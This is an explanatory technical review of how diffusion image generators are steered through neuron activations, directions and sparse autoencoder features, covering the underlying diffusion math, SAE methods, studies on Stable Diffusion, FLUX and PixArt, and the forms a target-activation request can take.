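# Controlling diffusion image generators through neuron activations and sparse autoencoder features

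## How diffusion image generators and sparse autoencoders work

A diffusion image generator turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. At each step, a neural network estimates which part of the current image is noise. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two well-known families of these generators. People normally control a generator with a prompt, a short text that describes the picture they want. Researchers have also found ways to control it through activations, which neural networks compute while the picture takes shape. An activation is the number that one unit of a network outputs for a particular input. The unit can be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons), or a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network.

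Activations are useful for control because they are numbers. A unit that responds to fur has a value one can measure and try to set, whereas the prompt "a very furry dog" cannot specify an exact amount of fur. This approach has already been applied to quite different tasks. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) suppresses features inside Stable Diffusion to stop it from drawing an unwanted style or object. *ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) steers a newer version of Stable Diffusion until a second network, given the picture, outputs a requested score for a property such as the slip resistance of a tyre tread.

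### Adding noise and removing it

Much of the later work builds on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. They took a training picture x₀, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mixed it with Gaussian noise ε, meaning one random number from a standard bell curve for every value in the picture:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

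In this schedule, as the step number t runs from 1 to 1,000, the constant aₜ falls from almost 1 to about 0.00004. The picture therefore has a weight of only 0.6 percent in the last mixture, which is practically pure noise.

The network receives xₜ and t and outputs a guess at the noise, ε̂. Training shrinks the squared difference between ε̂ and ε, averaged over random pictures, random steps and random noise. That is the whole objective. But the mixing formula has only two unknowns, so a guess at the noise is at the same time a guess at the finished picture:

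x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

This clean-image estimate exists at every step, long before there is a finished picture, and many control methods act on it.

The same error in the network's guess at the noise causes a larger error in the estimate of the clean image when the sample is noisier. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, a is 0.64, and the noise at that pixel is −1. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network guesses that the noise is −0.9, the estimate is (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, which is off by 0.075. In a much noisier sample, with a = 0.01, the same error of 0.1 in the noise causes an error of about 1 in the pixel, half the range from black to white. Early estimates also tend to be blurred, because the guess that minimises squared error is an average over all the pictures that could have produced the noisy sample. Ho and colleagues found that large shapes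 appear in the estimate first during generation and details appear last.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that predicting the noise and predicting the clean picture are mathematically equivalent, and *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising the error in one also minimises the error in the other. In practice, though, they are not quite interchangeable. Early on, Ho and colleagues tried predicting the picture directly and got worse samples.

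To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step it computes ε̂ and x̂₀, then combines the estimate with the current sample and, in many samplers, some fresh noise to form a slightly less noisy sample. The original method needed 1,000 network runs per image. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), the older Stable Diffusion versions need about 50, and SDXL-Turbo, a variant distilled for speed, needs one to four.

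Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters, 2026) describes it as learning straighter paths between noise and data. The noisy sample is a weighted average of the clean sample z₀ and the noise ε, z = (1 − σ) · z₀ + σ · ε, with a noise level σ between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − z₀ (some papers flip the sign), so the clean estimate is z − σv. Tang and colleagues use this form with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

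### Working on a compressed picture

Running a network over every pixel of a large picture dozens of times takes a lot of computation, much of which goes into detail that nobody can see. In one of Ho and colleagues' small-image models, more than half of the information needed to store a picture exactly described imperceptible differences. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore split training into two stages. They first trained an image autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a small array and a decoder turns the array back into a picture. They then froze the autoencoder and trained the diffusion network only on the compressed arrays. These arrays are called latent images, and the overall design is called latent diffusion.

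A 512 by 512 colour picture has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and keeps four values per position, so the latent image is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The encoder learned what to store in the four values, so they have no fixed meaning such as red, green or blue.

Rombach and colleagues trained the image autoencoder with a perceptual loss, which compares pictures through the activations of a vision network, and an adversarial loss, which penalises patches that a second network can tell from real ones. In one of their two variants, they also nudged the latent images slightly towards a standard bell curve, as in a variational autoencoder (VAE). None of this requires exact pixels, so an image that is encoded and then decoded looks convincingly like the original but loses some detail, which can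 include a pattern that some unit responds to.

All the formulas above still apply, with the latent image in place of the pixels. The clean-image estimate is then also a latent image, so anyone who wants to view it or run another network on it must first decode it.

### Where the activations are

The denoising network has two main designs. Lu (2026), a textbook on generative models, covers both as architectures used in current image and video synthesis.

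Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages, processes a coarse version at a bottleneck and enlarges it again. Shortcuts carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The network uses the same weights at every step and takes the step number as an extra input. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which Rombach and colleagues feed to the U-Net by cross-attention. At each image position, a cross-attention layer computes a weight for every text vector and passes on the weighted mixture.

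Each layer of the U-Net has a grid of positions, with one vector of activations at each position. Cywiński and Deja work with a block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose output is a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, each with 1,280 numbers. For a 512-pixel picture, one grid position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. At each of the 50 steps, the block produces a new set of 327,680 activations, 20 times as many numbers as in the latent image. "The activation of neuron 700" therefore refers to a single number only when the layer, grid position and step are also specified.

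A layer's activations at one step partly predict its activations at later steps. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every tenth step. A linear function of each recording explained 67 percent of the variance in the next.

The other design is the diffusion transformer, which Peebles and Xie (2022) introduced in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* as a replacement for the U-Net. It cuts the latent image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, or token. With patches of 2 by 2, a 64 by 64 latent image gives 1,024 tokens. Their largest model passes these through 28 layers as vectors of 1,152 numbers. The grid never shrinks, and each token keeps its place in the picture from the first layer to the last. The step number and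 the class label act through learned scale and shift factors that are the same for all tokens. For control, the activations are organized as in a U-Net, with one vector per position, layer and step.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image generators exaggerate the influence of the prompt when they sample. The usual method is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition (a class label in their case, a prompt in text-to-image models) with a blank at random, so that one network learned to predict the noise with the condition and without it. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler extrapolates from one prediction through the other:

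ε̂ = ε_blank + s · (ε_prompt − ε_blank)

A scale of s = 1 gives the ordinary prediction. If the two predictions for some value are 0.2 and 0.3, a scale of 5 gives 0.7, well above both.

Guidance makes pictures more realistic but less varied. Peebles and Xie measured both effects in their largest model on 256-pixel pictures, using precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that pass for real ones, and recall, roughly the share of the real variety that the generated pictures cover. Without guidance, both were 0.67. At a guidance scale of 1.5, precision rose to 0.83 and recall fell to 0.57. Text-to-image work often uses much higher scales, such as 5 in *ScoreDial* and 9 in *SAeUron*, but strong guidance can also introduce defects. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that errors that are harmless in either prediction alone can distort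 the result once the sampler combines the two. In its tests on small images, saturated colours and background noise persisted at the largest scale even after a correction for such errors.

The network now produces two sets of activations per step, one for each run, and an intervention can change one set or both. Cywiński and Deja train their sparse autoencoder on the prompted run only but apply it to both. The formula also multiplies any difference between the runs by the guidance scale, so Tang and colleagues feed their requested score into both runs to avoid amplifying its effect.

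Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older method, classifier guidance, which pushes the sample at each step along the gradient of a separately trained classifier. Classifier-free guidance doesn't need that gradient. Pushing the sample along the gradient of a chosen activation derives from classifier guidance.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a way to find units that are easier to interpret. It takes the activation vector at one place in a network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. A feature's activation is the amount of it present in a given vector, and its feature direction is the vector the SAE adds to its reconstruction for each unit of that amount.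 Although an SAE also encodes and decodes, it is unrelated to the image autoencoder described above. It works on activations rather than pictures, and its encoding is usually longer than its input instead of shorter.

The version now common comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who built it for language models. For an activation vector h:

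z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature and computes a raw score for each. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature activations z. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, called its feature direction. The vector b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The SAE learns its features without labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

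In a toy example with two neurons, three features and k = 1, h = (4, 6) and b = (1, 1), so h − b = (3, 5). The encoder rows equal the feature directions.

| Feature | Feature direction | Raw score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 | 5.8 |

The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4.48, 5.64). It misses h by (−0.48, 0.36), a loss of 0.36. Keeping all three features would have given a much worse reconstruction, (7.48, 10.64), because their directions overlap. B has an activation of zero even though the second neuron is strongly active, because C accounts for that neuron's activity instead. A feature's activation therefore depends on the other features as well as on the vector itself.

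Earlier SAEs achieved sparsity by setting negative scores to zero and adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Some work on diffusion models, such as *CASL* (2026), still does this. Gao and colleagues object that the penalty pulls every positive activation towards zero. It also leaves the number of active features to trial and error, whereas TopK sets it directly. The pull towards zero matters a lot to someone who wants to set an activation to an exact value, because it biases the scale.

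Real dictionaries have far more than three features. Yeung and colleagues use 3,840 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about 50 active at a time, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million on GPT-4. Large dictionaries are prone to dead features, which stop activating for any input. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of features can end up dead. Countermeasures kept this to 7 percent in the 16-million-feature dictionary.

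Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need little change to work on image generators. Cywiński and Deja take the 16 by 16 grid of vectors from their chosen block and treat it as 256 separate training examples, ignoring each vector's position. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applies SAEs to SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator.

Two limitations of SAEs in language models also apply to image generators. First, an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the missing part can matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Cywiński and Deja therefore add the reconstruction error back after they edit. Second, an SAE may not have a feature for the concept one wants to control. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which treats the encoder as a set of detectors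 and the decoder as the generating half, warns that nothing guarantees the features form a complete list.

### Units inside the generator and units in an observer network

The features that Cywiński and Deja edit are units inside the generator. Later layers compute with these features while the picture is forming, so changing their activations changes the picture directly. However, the activations describe a noisy sample at one step. Getting them for a finished photograph requires adding noise to it and running the generator on the result.

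Tang and colleagues target a unit outside the image generator. They decode the clean-image estimate and pass it to an observer network, a separate vision network that takes finished pictures as input. As observers they use CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from pictures without captions. The unit is a weighted sum of the observer's outputs, fitted to between 100 and 479 human-rated images. It can be computed for any picture, whether a camera or a generator made it. The picture doesn't depend on the unit's value, so overwriting that value would have no effect. Raising the value requires changing the picture, which in a latent diffusion model means changing the latent image until the decoded result scores higher.

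### Three common measures

CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors CLIP assigns to a picture and a text, or to two pictures. Higher values mean a closer match. LPIPS distance compares two pictures by the activations they cause in a pretrained vision network, and it is low for pictures that look alike to people. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones by the mean and spread of their activations in an image classifier called Inception. A lower FID is better.

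FID is the standard measure of image quality, according to Peebles and Xie. Their largest model's FID fell from 9.62 to 2.27 when they raised classifier-free guidance to 1.5. FID is also sensitive to the choice of reference images. The best small-image model of Ho and colleagues scores 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. Because FID describes a set of images, it can't be used to check whether a single image has a requested property. CLIP similarity can be computed for a single image, but Tang and colleagues cite an assessment of the CLIP-based score as "unreliable and often inaccurate" for judging whether an image fits its text.

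All three measures rely on neural networks, so a method can score well by exploiting those networks. Ho and Salimans raised this concern about classifier guidance. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on that classifier, so it might improve classifier-based measures, including FID, without making better pictures. The same concern applies when a method steers by CLIP and is then scored by CLIP similarity.

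## Neurons, directions and learned features as things to control

At each position and denoising step, a layer of an image generator produces a vector of activations, h. To control the generator through a single number derived from h, people usually use a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. These can behave quite differently even when they respond to the same thing.

A neuron is one entry of h, so the activation of neuron i is hᵢ. In transformers, researchers usually reserve the word for the hidden units of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the small networks that follow the attention layers. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which is a reason to treat it as a separate part. A transformer also has a residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Because the outputs are only added together, little in the design makes a single entry of this vector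 a more natural unit than a mixture of several.

A direction is a vector d of length 1, and its activation is the dot product d · h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + … A neuron is the special case where one entry of d is 1 and the rest are 0. A simple way to get a direction for fur is to average h over pictures with fur, subtract the average over pictures without it, and scale the result to length 1.

An SAE feature's activation is its raw score if TopK keeps it, and zero otherwise. The toy SAE from the previous section has b = (1, 1), k = 1 and the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows how much the TopK rule affects its feature activations when the first neuron's activation falls and the second stays at 6.

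| h | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) | Feature C | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 6 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 0 |
| (2.7, 6) | 6 | 6.42 | 5.02 | 0 |
| (2.6, 6) | 6 | 6.36 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 6) | 6 | 5.4 | 0 | 5 |

Between the second and third rows, h barely changes, but feature C drops from 5.02 to 0 because B's score overtakes C's. The value along the direction with the same two numbers changes smoothly throughout. Real SAEs keep many features active at once, so only the weakest active one is at risk of dropping to 0, and the jumps are usually smaller.

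### Early work with neurons

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that correspond to a particular subject, such as somebody's cat. Their "neurons" are weights in the attention layers, which have the same values for every picture, so there is no activation to measure or request.

Liu and colleagues started with a few photographs of a particular cat and a loss L that is low when the generator draws that cat in response to a rare word in the prompt and still draws other cats normally. Shrinking a weight θ by a small fraction δ changes the loss by about −δ · θ · ∂L/∂θ, so shrinking lowers the loss when θ · ∂L/∂θ is positive. They added up this product for each weight over several rounds of gradual shrinking, then set every weight with a large enough total to zero.

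Zeroing an average of 1.32 percent of the attention weights made a single subject appear, without any retraining. In one layer, the weights for a cat and those for a wooden pot overlapped by only 2.42 percent, and zeroing both sets let the generator draw the two together. CLIP similarity to the prompt was 0.361 for single subjects, against 0.352 for Custom Diffusion, which retrains part of the network. The method therefore works about as well as competing methods, but it only adds a subject or leaves it out, with no scale to adjust.

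Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) worked with activations in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They first searched for the layers that control an artist's style by giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist and giving the other layers the original prompt. They looked for the smallest group of layers that removed the style, which was two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

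They then compared the activations of the 1,280 neurons in those layers' key and value vectors on prompts with and without an artist's name, such as Van Gogh. They ranked the neurons by z-score, which measures the difference in activation relative to the usual spread, and set the top 30, 50 or 100 to zero during generation. This lowered the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the artist's style. Zeroing more neurons removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse.

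Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, used a similar ranking to find neurons tied to memorised pictures. They had 500 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training picture, either exactly or in its general composition. Their search for the neurons behind each copy had three steps:

1. They recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation on ordinary prompts. For a memorised prompt with activation a, they computed z = (a − μ) / σ.
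2. They switched off every neuron with z above 5 or below −5, and lowered this threshold by 0.25 at a time until the copying stopped. In each further round they also added the most active neurons of each layer, since a neuron that varies a lot may never reach a high z.
3. They switched neurons back on, first a whole layer at a time and then one by one, and kept off only those whose return would have brought the copying back.

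Hintersdorf and colleagues tested for copying at every stage of their method using only the first denoising step, which is faster than generating finished pictures. One step is enough because a memorised prompt leads to almost the same first change whatever the starting noise.

The search found a median of 4 neurons for exact copies and 21 for copied compositions. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. Switching off the neurons found for exact copies reduced similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09 on a copy-detection score where 1 means identical, compared with 0.80 after switching off random neurons. Similarity to the prompt barely changed, and image quality on other prompts stayed about the same even with 750 neurons off.

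This is strong evidence that a few neurons can control something specific, but scaling their activations gives little graded control. When Hintersdorf and colleagues multiplied the activations by a positive factor instead of zero, the copying decreased only slightly, and negative factors did no better than zero. They also point out that these neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the network carry out.

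The neurons in both activation studies are also limited as controls because they are in the key and value layers of cross-attention. These layers take only the prompt's text vectors as input, so the neurons' activations are the same at every denoising step and for every picture the prompt produces. Setting how much fur is visible requires a unit that responds to the picture.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

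Basu and colleagues suspect that removing style neurons damaged the pictures because those neurons also carry other visual information. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, which means that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

Two neurons, for instance, can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction and the directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. Later layers can recover the correct strengths by ignoring negative readings. But when the second and third concepts occur together, each with strength 1, h is (−1, 0), and the readings along their directions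 are 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if few concepts occur at once. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other and interfere much less.

In this example the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts, so setting it would not determine the value of any one of them. An SAE whose dictionary held the three directions would have one feature for each. Researchers give this as their main reason for preferring SAE features to neurons. An SAE represents activations using many directions, with few active at a time, which is the structure expected under superposition.

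### The case that neurons are already legible

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued that superposition was mostly a misreading. He helped find the original example in 2019, when he and Chris Olah saw a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this as a way of storing the car feature for later neurons to read. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

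His main new evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but kept the model size and training data the same, he found that 99 to 100 percent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several more specific ones. If lack of space caused superposition, the neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things.

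Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He thinks much of what looks like polysemanticity is growth from one meaning to a neighbouring one. In one example, a neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

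Other work from November 2026 partly supports him. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, so it seems polysemantic only when judged by what activates it. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

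*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even a neuron that is easy to describe is a weak control if a great many others matter at the same time.

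None of this evidence comes from diffusion generators. InceptionV1 takes finished pictures as input, so Cammarata's results on it are more relevant to units in an observer network than to units in a generator. The debate is also mainly about MLP neurons, while many SAEs for image generators work on the residual stream or on the output of a whole block. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. If she is right, SAEs would still be useful there.

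A direct comparison in an image generator favours SAEs. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, scored SAE features and MLP neurons from the same layer of FLUX.1. The neurons were generally less interpretable, though several had exceptionally high scores. The best neurons responded to connected areas of the picture with a fixed meaning. The comparison covered one layer and used one automated scoring method, and Cammarata argues that in earlier work weak tools made neurons look worse than they are, so the comparison would be worth repeating with the newer methods.

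### What SAEs have found in image generators

Researchers have trained SAEs on several generators besides FLUX. Huang and colleagues used PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, while Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net, in *Revelio*. The studies' choices differ a lot, so their results are hard to compare.

| Study | Activations | Dictionary size | Active at once | Test of interpretability |
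|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 Schnell, residual stream, first step | 64,000 | 64 | Descriptions and scores by an AI model |
| Huang and colleagues | PixArt-α, 28 layers, many steps | 16 times the vector length, up to 73,728 | 5 percent | Examples |
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over the picture | A multiple of 1,280 | 32 | Class labels and GPT-4o |

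If the 5 percent for PixArt is a share of the dictionary, the largest SAE uses about 3,700 features for each vector, compared with 64 on FLUX. With thousands of active features, each one probably accounts for a much smaller part of the picture.

When Shabalin and colleagues first trained an SAE on FLUX, more than 99 percent of its features were dead, though the fewer than 1,000 live ones still explained over 60 percent of the variance. Most features died because a few dozen directions carried most of the variance in the residual stream, so the SAE could lower its loss by describing those and neglecting the rest. The researchers then whitened the activations, which means they rotated the vectors so that the entries became uncorrelated, then shifted and rescaled each entry to have mean 0 and variance 1. This made every direction count equally in the loss, and the share of dead features fell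 below 30 percent. Rescaling without the rotation worked about as well.

To score a feature, they painted its activations in blue on the pictures that activated it most. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the common pattern, then judged whether the description fitted individual pictures. By this measure, SAE features did about as well as those from ITDA, a method that needs less compute and adds an activation vector to its dictionary when it can't yet reconstruct that vector well. By eye, however, ITDA features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while SAE features mostly stood for objects such as hats and faces. A high score shows that a feature has a describable pattern, but not that a user would want to control that pattern.

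Shabalin and colleagues also added feature directions to chosen areas of the image during generation. This often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They added the directions only in the first five of seven steps, because adding them throughout caused visible defects.

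Kim and colleagues used photographs with known class labels, which the SAE never saw. For each feature, they took the ten pictures that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers, which is 0 if all ten belong to the same class. On a dataset of pets with 37 breeds in roughly equal numbers, the average over the 1,000 most active features was between 8.59 and 9.90, depending on the layer. This is close to the value of about 10 that ten pictures chosen at random would give. Some features do respond to a single breed, such as Persian cats or Newfoundland dogs, but the average feature does not.

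The results on ImageNet are much stronger. The U-Net's bottleneck scored 25, while choosing at random among the 1,000 classes would give well over 200. Part of this difference may come from the class numbering, which puts many related animals next to each other.

The kind of feature depends on the layer. In the bottleneck, Kim and colleagues found broad features of composition, such as animals on a blanket or dogs seen from the side. They found features for specific breeds in a middle layer of the decoder, and for textures such as grass in a later one. GPT-4o classified 47 percent of the top features in the middle layer as fine-grained, against 25 percent in the bottleneck. It failed to find a pattern in only 1 or 2 percent of cases, but Kim and colleagues warn that its answers are noisy and depend heavily on the prompt. Because they averaged each activation over the whole picture before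 training, their features can indicate what a picture contains but not where it is.

Huang and colleagues sort the concepts they found in PixArt into three levels: spatial concepts such as "near", "far" and "shadow", classes such as "eagle", and details such as the eagle's beak. For each concept, they averaged the SAE's output over 1,000 pictures that contained it, then looked for the image patches most similar to that average. The resulting maps often highlight the right place. But an average over the whole dictionary can mix many features, so the maps are stronger evidence that the SAE preserves a concept than that a single feature represents it.

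They also edited pictures through the SAE in the second-to-last layer. Removing the strongest features stripped the Rococo ornament from a house, and scaling others made a boy look gradually older. They concede that specialised methods produce better edits, especially in complex scenes.

### Dictionaries and changing noise levels

A diffusion generator runs the same layer on almost pure noise at the start and on an almost finished picture at the end, so the layer's activations change along the way. In FLUX, the vectors in the residual stream generally get longer as generation proceeds, by up to about a factor of ten. The features also change in meaning. On Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects, Kim and colleagues got their best score, 8.17, at noise step 200 of 1,000. At step 500, where the picture is much noisier, the score was twice as bad.

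One option is to train a separate SAE for each step, as Kim and colleagues did. Each SAE then fits its step well, but feature 12 at one step is unrelated to feature 12 at the next. Shabalin and colleagues trained only on the first step, so their scores don't cover later steps. A single SAE for all steps keeps the feature numbering consistent, but it has to describe very different activations with one set of directions. Yeung and colleagues tried another approach, residualized temporal SAEs.

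Huang and colleagues give the SAE the step number. For each step t, their SAE adjusts the activation vector x entry by entry:

x′ = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

Suppose an entry is 2 at one step, where the scale is 0.5 and the shift is −0.1. The adjusted value is 2 × (1 + 0.5) − 0.1 = 2.9. If the same kind of content gives an entry of 4 at a later step, a scale of −0.25 and a shift of −0.1 also produce 2.9, so the same feature can respond to both. The scale and shift start from the values that the generator's normalisation layers use at each step, and training then refines them.

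The benefit on PixArt was modest. On pictures outside the training set, the mean squared error fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction rose from 0.935 to 0.944. The SAE also learned considerably faster. The same activation vector can now give different feature activations at different steps, so a feature value used for control means little without the step.

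### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how the network computed them. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses a closely related method, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector from itself. Like an SAE, it does this through a large dictionary with few active features. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector that reads the MLP's input and a feature direction that adds to the MLP's output. Mazur and colleagues can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature influences another in a later layer.

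They trained transcoders for FLUX.1 Schnell, whose first 19 blocks process picture and text in separate streams that interact through attention. At the three layers they compared, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate. They used the same kind of step adjustment as Huang and colleagues, but it mattered more here. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

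To trace a feature, Mazur and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed for one prompt and one step. If the set of active features is also fixed, the rest of the computation is linear, so the target feature's score is a constant plus a sum of contributions, each an earlier feature's activation times a weight. In their simplified graphs, earlier features account for only 46 percent of a picture feature's score on average, and approximation errors account for another 30 percent.

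The graphs show that the prompt quickly loses influence. For 20 picture features, the text stream supplied 89.9 percent of the total contribution at the first of four steps and 5.4 percent at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72.2 percent of pictures when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

They also used the graphs to choose which features to change. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. On eight such prompts, the requested colour appeared in 36.2 percent of pictures. Suppressing the feature that responds to red areas raised this to 56.2 percent, so a feature that clearly detects red gave only partial control over it. Suppressing three text features from its graph as well raised the rate to 82.1 percent, but destroyed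 the object in 13.8 percent of pictures. Choosing the three additional features by how often they were active together with the red feature gave 76.7 percent, which is not significantly lower, but destroyed the object in 21.7 percent of pictures.

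## What it means to ask for a target activation

The experiments described so far mostly switched units off, scaled them or added a fixed amount to them, without aiming for a particular value. A user who wants a unit for fur to be strongly active could want any of four things: a picture in which the unit's activation is as large as possible, pictures in which it always exceeds a threshold, a set of pictures in which it has a certain average, or a certain value in every picture. A method designed for one of these can fail badly at another.

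We can write each request as a probability distribution over pictures. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images, which a diffusion generator approximates, and let s(x) be the unit's activation on picture x. The picture alone determines s if the unit is in an observer network, but if the unit is inside the generator, the user also has to fix the denoising step and the noise.

A layer has an activation at every position, so the user needs a rule for combining these activations into one number. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) set negative activations to zero, then add 0.3 times the largest activation to 0.7 times the average. A feature with a maximum of 20 and an average of 2 then has s = 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4.

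Many distributions q(x) can satisfy the same request, and the natural choice is the one closest to p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when q and p are the same. If q keeps only one natural image in 44, the divergence is ln 44 = 3.78.

| Request | Closest distribution to p |
|---|---|
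| As large as possible | Only the picture with the highest s(x) |
| Above m in every picture | p(x) / P(s > m) where s(x) > m, zero elsewhere |
| Average of m over many pictures | p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z, with β set so that the average is m |
| Value c in every picture | p(x) limited to pictures with s(x) = c, or approximately p(x) · exp(−(λ/2)(s(x) − c)²) / Z with a large λ |

Z stands for whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

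The difference between requiring an average across samples and requiring a value in every sample is well known in other fields. *Maximum entropy methods for texture synthesis* (De Bortoli, Desolneux and colleagues, 2019) uses the physics terms "macrocanonical" for the average and "microcanonical" for the exact value, and applies the idea to activations of an image classifier. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives an example from language in which every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. Its theorem covers both kinds of constraint.

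### As large as possible

Activation maximisation starts from noise or an existing image and changes it step by step along the gradient of the activation s(x). Researchers use it to learn what a unit responds to. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) notes that maximising the activation alone often gives uninterpretable images. Most methods therefore maximise s(x) − λR(x), where R penalises unnatural properties such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Others search only images that a generator can produce. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searches over the input code of an image generator, and *DEXTER* (2025) searches over prompts for Stable Diffusion.

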